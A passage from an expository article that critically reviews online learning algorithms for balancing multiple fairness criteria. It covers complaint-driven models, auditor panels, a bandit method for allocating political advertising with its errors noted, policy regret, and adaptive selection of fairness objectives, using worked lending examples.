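With these made-up figures, the bank loses 10 per step if it fixes nothing, 6 if it fixes only error rates, and 7 if it fixes the other two criteria, so it should fix error rates. It can work out the figure of 7 without trying that state if complaints about one criterion don't depend on the status of the others. It then needs to observe only four states, one with nothing fixed and one for each criterion fixed alone. With 20 criteria there could be over a million states, but the bank would need to observe only 21. If complaints depend on pairs of criteria, the number of states to visit is at most four times the number of such dependencies.

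Awasthi and colleagues give two kinds of algorithm. The simpler one visits each of the necessary states, stays for a set number of steps to estimate its losses, then moves to the state that looks best and remains there. Its regret over T steps grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average excess loss per step halves when the system runs eight times as long. The other algorithm keeps revising its estimates. It subtracts a margin from each estimated loss, which leads it to try criterion settings with few observations, because the margin shrinks as observations accumulate. It also stays in each chosen state for several steps to avoid incurring fixing costs too often. Its regret grows roughly as √T, so the average excess loss halves when the system runs four times as long. This second algorithm is practical only if complaints about each criterion depend on few other criteria.

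Both guarantees require many steps and a subroutine that finds the best state from the estimates, which is a hard problem in general. By the formula for the simpler algorithm, a bank with three criteria and four states to visit would need more than about 50,000 steps to get past exploration. The constants in such proofs are conservative, so a real system could explore for less time, but during that time it would still make loan decisions under rules that would probably be replaced.

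### Complaints without a pattern

Those algorithms assume that each state produces complaints at a steady average rate. Awasthi and colleagues also consider complaints that arrive in any order. In this version, a fixed criterion attracts no complaints. They measure an algorithm by its *competitive ratio*, the largest factor by which its total loss can exceed the lowest loss achievable by someone who knew all the complaints in advance.

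If no criteria conflict, the bank can wait until its total loss from complaints about a criterion equals the loss from fixing it, and then fix it. This rule keeps the bank's overall loss to at most twice the lowest possible.

The same rule can fail badly when criteria conflict. Suppose there are two conflicting criteria, and fixing the first adds 1 to the total loss while fixing the second adds 100. The bank receives 100 complaints about the second criterion, then one about the first, and this pattern repeats 50 times. Each complaint about an unfixed criterion adds a loss of 1. The best plan is to fix the second criterion once and tolerate the 50 complaints about the first, for a total loss of 150. The rule switches back and forth, losing 202 in each cycle and 10,100 overall.

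Awasthi and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by making recent fixes harder to reverse. Each fix creates a barrier equal to its cost, and complaints about conflicting criteria must reduce that barrier to zero before the algorithm switches. The competitive ratio is at most 2B + 4, where B is the largest loss from a single complaint and every fix costs at least 1. With B = 1, the total loss is at most six times the best possible. This bound is loose, and few banks would be satisfied with a loss that large.

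Awasthi and colleagues used only artificial data in their 2020 experiments. They generated random conflict graphs, including some with 50 and 100 criteria, and drew fixing costs between 1 and 5. The √T algorithm did much better when each criterion's complaints depended on few other criteria, while the simpler algorithm was preferable when they depended on many.

A later version, *A Theory of Learning with Competing Objectives and User Feedback* by Awasthi, Cortes and colleagues, adds a test on the Adult income data. The test uses five criteria: overall accuracy, the true positive rates for Black and white people, and each group's AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner. In one run, four combinations of these criteria were achievable, and the √T algorithm quickly settled on the best of them.

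### Whose complaints count?

Awasthi and colleagues describe their model as more democratic than a fixed definition because it responds to how people react. But some people are more likely to complain than others. Suppose the bank's starting rule wrongly turns away 100 people in group A and 40 in group B, which is the same rate in both groups. If half of those in A complain but only a tenth of those in B, the bank receives 50 complaints from A and 4 from B. An algorithm that counts complaints would treat the harm in A as more than twelve times as large, although it affects only two and a half times as many people.

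The later version acknowledges that a loss based on the volume of complaints favours the people who complain most, and warns that a coordinated group could flood the system to force a new criterion into the graph. It suggests that a classifier or a person could discard irrelevant complaints, which protects the system from attack but gives whoever does the filtering a good deal of power.

In the Adult experiment, Awasthi and colleagues compute losses from the model's performance instead of counting complaints. For example, a group's true positive rate adds to the loss if it differs from the overall rate by more than 0.005. The algorithm then minimises the sum of five such losses, with equal weights. This is a sensible choice, but the experiment includes no real complaints, and the sum still contains the weights that the bank was struggling to choose. Their general framework also assumes that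 somebody has already decided how much each kind of complaint should count.

Auditors are an alternative to complaints. Gillen and colleagues' algorithm relied on one regulator who never made a mistake. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) instead uses panels whose members can change and may be inconsistent. Its learner sees the true outcome only for people who get a positive prediction, just as a bank sees repayment only from people it lends to. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) allows any number of auditors and a broad class of rules for combining their reports. A panel can examine decisions about people who would never complain, but someone has to appoint it and decide, for instance, whether one objection is enough to count as a violation. These auditors also judge only whether similar people are treated similarly, not whether groups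 are.

### Selling political advertisements

Zhou, Marecek and Shorten (2025), in *Learning Time-Varying Convexifications of Multiple Fairness Measures*, build on the 2020 model but assume that the system sees only part of the feedback. They published a revised version as *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback* (2026). Their example is a social media platform that sells political advertising and has to give parties equal opportunity, which could be measured by spending, prices, views or reach. Each party's share could be the same, or it could follow the last election or current polls. The platform also wants revenue, and opinions about the right balance change over time.

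The model is again a graph, with one kind of node for actions and another for fairness regularisers. An action might be selling the next unit of advertising space to a particular party. Each regulariser has a state, such as the number of units a party has received so far, and returns a penalty that depends on that state. An edge from an action to a regulariser means that the action changes the regulariser's state. An edge from one action to another means that taking the first also reveals the reward the second would have earned.

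The learning algorithm uses only this graph's edges between actions, which affect what the platform can observe. Unlike Awasthi and colleagues' graph, this one has no edges showing that two fairness measures conflict.

In the 2025 preprint, the reward in round t is

reward = income + w₁,ₜ f₁(s₁,ₜ) + … + w_J,ₜ f_J(s_J,ₜ).

Here sⱼ,ₜ is the state of regulariser j, fⱼ maps that state to a negative number when the allocation is unfair, and wⱼ,ₜ is the regulariser's weight, which can change between rounds. The platform doesn't know the weights, the income function or how states respond to actions. The published version adds up the penalties without explicit weights.

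### How the algorithm chooses

The method is an existing algorithm from Alon, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2014), in *Nonstochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Graph-Structured Feedback*. It keeps a score φᵢ for each action i, starting at 1, and repeats five steps:

1. Find the exploration probabilities ξᵢ that give the least visible action the best possible chance of having its reward revealed.
2. Set the probability of each action to pᵢ = (1 − γ) × φᵢ/Φ + γ × ξᵢ, where Φ is the sum of the scores and γ is the share of exploration.
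3. Draw one action at random with these probabilities, take it, and observe its reward and any others it reveals.
4. Estimate every action's reward as (rᵢ + β)/qᵢ if the platform saw it and β/qᵢ if not. Here qᵢ is the probability of seeing that reward, and β is a small bonus that counts for more when an action is rarely visible.
5. Multiply each score φᵢ by exp(η × estimated reward), where η is the learning rate.

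If the feedback graph stays the same, the first step is necessary only once.

Suppose the bank uses this algorithm to choose among its starting rule, the equal-errors rule and the equal-approvals rule. In each round, it sees only the reward of the rule it uses. η is 0.1 and, for simplicity, β is zero. Each rule starts with a probability of 1/3. The algorithm draws the equal-errors rule, which gets a reward of 0.5. Dividing this by the chance of seeing it gives an estimate of 0.5/(1/3) = 1.5. The division makes up for the rounds in which the bank doesn't see the rule's reward, so the estimates are right on average. The rule's score rises to exp(0.15) ≈ 1.16. With γ = 0.3, its probability in the next round is about 0.36, and the other two have about 0.32 each.

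The preprint's first step contains a mistake. The chance of seeing an action's reward is the sum of the probabilities of the actions that reveal it, but the formula sums the probabilities of the actions whose rewards that action reveals. The two sums are equal if all the edges run both ways. But if action a reveals b's reward and b doesn't reveal a's, the preprint's formula makes the algorithm explore with b when it should explore with a, which reveals both rewards.

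### More feedback, less regret

Alon and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of this algorithm is at most about

√(log(K/δ) × [mas(G₁) + … + mas(G_T)]),

up to constants and smaller terms. K is the number of actions and Gₜ is the feedback graph in round t. The number mas(G) is the size of the largest acyclic subgraph, meaning the largest set of actions among which no path of edges leads back to its starting point.

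If every action reveals every reward, any two actions form a cycle, so mas is 1 and regret grows as √T. If each action reveals only its own reward, there are no edges, so mas is K and regret grows as √(KT). With 100 actions, the bound is ten times larger when the bank sees only the reward of the action it takes. Adding edges can lower mas but never raise it, and a larger mas means a weaker guarantee. A remark in Zhou and colleagues' published version misstates this relationship. A footnote in the preprint also swaps the two extremes, giving the lower regret to the case where the learner sees only one reward.

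Extra feedback doesn't always improve this bound, as the bank example shows. Suppose the bank's reward is income minus a penalty on the approval gap. Suppose also that the equal-errors rule lends to everyone the starting rule would lend to, and that the starting rule lends to everyone the equal-approvals rule would lend to. Using a broader rule then reveals how a narrower one would have done, because the bank learns whether each person the narrower rule would lend to repays. The reverse isn't true, so all the edges run from broader rules to narrower ones. There are therefore no cycles and mas is 3, the same as with no shared feedback, so the bound is no better. Alon and colleagues have another algorithm, Exp3-DOM, whose bound does improve in such cases, but that bound holds only on average.

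### A simulated election campaign

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on real revenue data from 100,000 ad impressions (single displays of an advertisement), with simulated political advertisers. In the preprint, the three actions are selling space to the Conservatives, the Liberals or third-party candidates, with target shares of 30%, 60% and 10%. Runs last from 30 to 70 rounds, with five trials for each length and randomly generated feedback graphs. The published version uses five parties, 30 to 80 rounds, 30 trials and three feedback graphs.

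The preprint compares the algorithm's total reward with two benchmarks chosen in hindsight: the best single action repeated in every round, and the best sequence of actions. This shows how far the algorithm falls short of the best choices in hindsight. The preprint doesn't compare it with any rival method, such as random choice or a rule that sells to whichever party is furthest below its target, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm is better than something simpler.

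Every regulariser in the preprint also has a weight of 0.1 in every round. Changing weights motivate the work and appear in its title, but the simulation doesn't include them.

### Does it learn the weights?

The algorithm learns which action earns a high reward and outputs a set of scores for actions. None of its five steps estimates a fairness weight, although both versions describe these weights as unknown in advance and needing to be learned.

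The algorithm also couldn't recover the weights from what it observes. Suppose the bank's income is 0.8, its approval gap is 0.3, its error gap is 0.15 and the reward is 0.65. The total penalty is then 0.15, which fits a weight of 0.5 on the approval gap and none on the error gap. It also fits a weight of 1 on the error gap and none on the approval gap. The algorithm receives only the reward of 0.65 and doesn't need to distinguish between these two sets of weights.

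An algorithm can balance the measures correctly without explicit weights if it maximises a reward that reflects what people want, but someone has to supply that reward in every round. If the bank calculates the reward from a formula, the formula already contains the weights. The published version leaves them out, which amounts to giving every penalty a weight of one. If people rate each outcome, they make the judgment themselves and the algorithm only follows it.

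Without explicit weights, the result is also harder to question. A regulator can inspect the final value of a Lagrange multiplier, and people can check elicited weights against their views, but a list of probabilities for selling to each party doesn't show why the platform prefers one sale to another. Zhou and colleagues mention work by Ospina, Simonetto and Dall'Anese on learning people's preference functions while a system is operating, which is closer to learning the trade-off itself.

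### How strong is the guarantee?

The regret bound compares the algorithm with the best single action, not the best changing sequence. This is a very low standard for political advertising, where the best single action gives all the space to one party. Even if that party has a 60% target, after 50 rounds it has 20 units too many, and the others are short by 15 and 5. A platform that rotates among the parties could stay within about a unit of every target.

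The bound also doesn't require the algorithm to adapt when people's views change. Suppose one of the bank's rules earns a reward of 1 in each round in the first half of the year and 0 in the second, and another rule does the opposite. Either rule, used all year, earns half the possible total, so an algorithm that never switched between them would have no regret by this standard. No algorithm can be guaranteed to match the best sequence of rules for arbitrary rewards. If a coin toss decides in each round which of two rules earns 1 and which earns 0, the best sequence in hindsight earns 1 every round, while any algorithm earns about half that total.

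Zhou and colleagues illustrate the two benchmarks with a two-round example. Only party 2 pays for space in the first round, and only party 1 pays in the second. Each payment is 1 unit of income. Selling to the paying party in each round earns 2. Selling to party 1 in both rounds appears to earn 0 + 1 = 1, but the preprint's total is 2 because its formula multiplies each round's price by all the space a party has received so far. In the second round, the platform therefore gets paid for two units, including the one it sold in the first.

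| Choice | Income | Fairness penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party 2, then party 1 | 2 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| Party 1 twice, preprint's income formula | 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| Party 1 twice, each unit paid for once | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

If the platform gets paid once for each unit, the best sequence of changing actions beats the best single action by 1.13 instead of 0.13. The example therefore greatly understates how far the single-action benchmark falls below the best possible result.

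### When past actions affect the reward

The two-round example also shows that the preprint's proof uses a different benchmark from its definition of regret. In the example, the benchmark chooses party 1 in both rounds and computes the totals from those choices, so party 1 has two units after the second round. The proof in the appendix instead uses the rewards that party 1 would have earned in each round given the algorithm's earlier choices. Suppose the algorithm sells to party 2 and then to party 1. By the preprint's own formula, the benchmark of always choosing party 1 is worth 1.60 under the definition but only 0.73 under the proof, and the theorem bounds regret against the second figure.

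Alon and colleagues, whose theorem the appendix follows, state this limit. Rewards may depend on past actions, but the benchmark assumes the rewards would have been the same whatever the learner had done. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) says that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation when the environment reacts to the learner.

The difference can be large in lending. Suppose refusing a group of applicants always gives a reward of 0.5. Lending to them gives 0.2 after a round of refusals, but 1 after a round of lending, because borrowers who have built up a credit record are better customers. A bank that refuses them for 100 rounds earns 50. In each of those rounds, lending would have earned only 0.2, so the bank has no regret in the ordinary sense. Lending from the start, however, would have earned 99.2.

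Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define *policy regret* to capture this loss. It compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by following another course of action from the start. They prove that if rewards can depend on all of the learner's past actions, no algorithm that sees only its own rewards can guarantee that average policy regret shrinks to zero. When rewards depend only on actions from a limited number of recent rounds, they can convert an ordinary algorithm into one with such a guarantee, for example by repeating each action for more rounds than that limit.

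The advertising states are running totals that include every past sale. The impossibility result concerns the worst case, and this platform could do much better by using the fact that each sale adds one to a total, but the algorithm doesn't use it. The 2020 complaint model handles the problem better because Awasthi and colleagues compare their algorithm with a policy that moves through its own states and incurs the complaints there. They can do this because they assume that the effect of each fix on the state is known in advance and that average complaints in each state don't change.

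Alon and colleagues' theorem also assumes that every reward is between 0 and 1, but in the preprint's simulation both income and penalties grow with the running totals. Dividing the rewards by the largest possible value would satisfy the assumption, but it would multiply the regret bound in the original units by the same value.

The simulated campaigns are also very short. With five actions, full feedback and 90% confidence, the leading term of Alon and colleagues' bound is about 32√T. When rewards are between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds can't exceed T, so the bound is uninformative until T exceeds about 1,000, or about 5,000 if each action reveals only its own reward. The algorithm may work well in 80 rounds, but the theorem isn't a reason to expect it.

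### Changing the set of measures

An algorithm can adjust which measures count instead of how much each one counts. *Fairness-aware Multiobjective Evolutionary Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Yao, 2024) does this during training. Its method evolves a population of neural networks over 100 generations. The 26 possible objectives are prediction loss and 25 fairness measures.

The method uses all 26 objectives for the first ten generations. After that, it can change the set in every generation, based on how the objectives have correlated across the population over the last ten. It picks the objective that conflicts most with the others, drops those whose correlation with it is above 0.22, and repeats this with the remaining objectives.

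These correlations change as the algorithm runs. On a dataset about drug use, the gap in false omission rates (the share of negative predictions that are wrong) correlated positively with a family of inequality indices in the first generation and negatively by the fiftieth. A set of measures chosen early can therefore miss a conflict that appears later, as with the bank's approval and error gaps.

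Zhang and colleagues compared their method with two others on 12 datasets, with 50 trials on each. One optimised all 26 objectives throughout. The other used prediction loss and six fixed fairness measures, one from each cluster in an earlier analysis of seven of the datasets. They scored each final population of models by its *hypervolume* across all 26 objectives, which measures how much of the space of possible results the models match or improve on.

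The adaptive method beat the full set on nine datasets and tied on three. The full set has so many objectives that nearly every model is better than the others at something, which makes it hard to choose among them. How the adaptive method compared with the fixed set depended on where that set came from.

| Datasets | Adaptive set better | Tie | Fixed set better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seven used to choose the fixed set | 2 | 3 | 2 |
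| The other five | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The fixed measures performed well on the data used to choose them and poorly on other data. This is a good reason not to copy a short list of measures from another project, and supports choosing them adaptively when no earlier analysis is available. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small datasets may partly explain why their method did less well in some cases.

The method adapts to the state of training but not to new applicants or new views about fairness, and people still have to choose from the population of models it produces. The hypervolume score also counts some concerns twice, since the gaps in true positive and false negative rates, for example, are always the same size. The selection rule uses only correlations, so even if the bank's stakeholders cared most about approval rates, the algorithm could drop that measure because another one had moved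 with it for ten generations.
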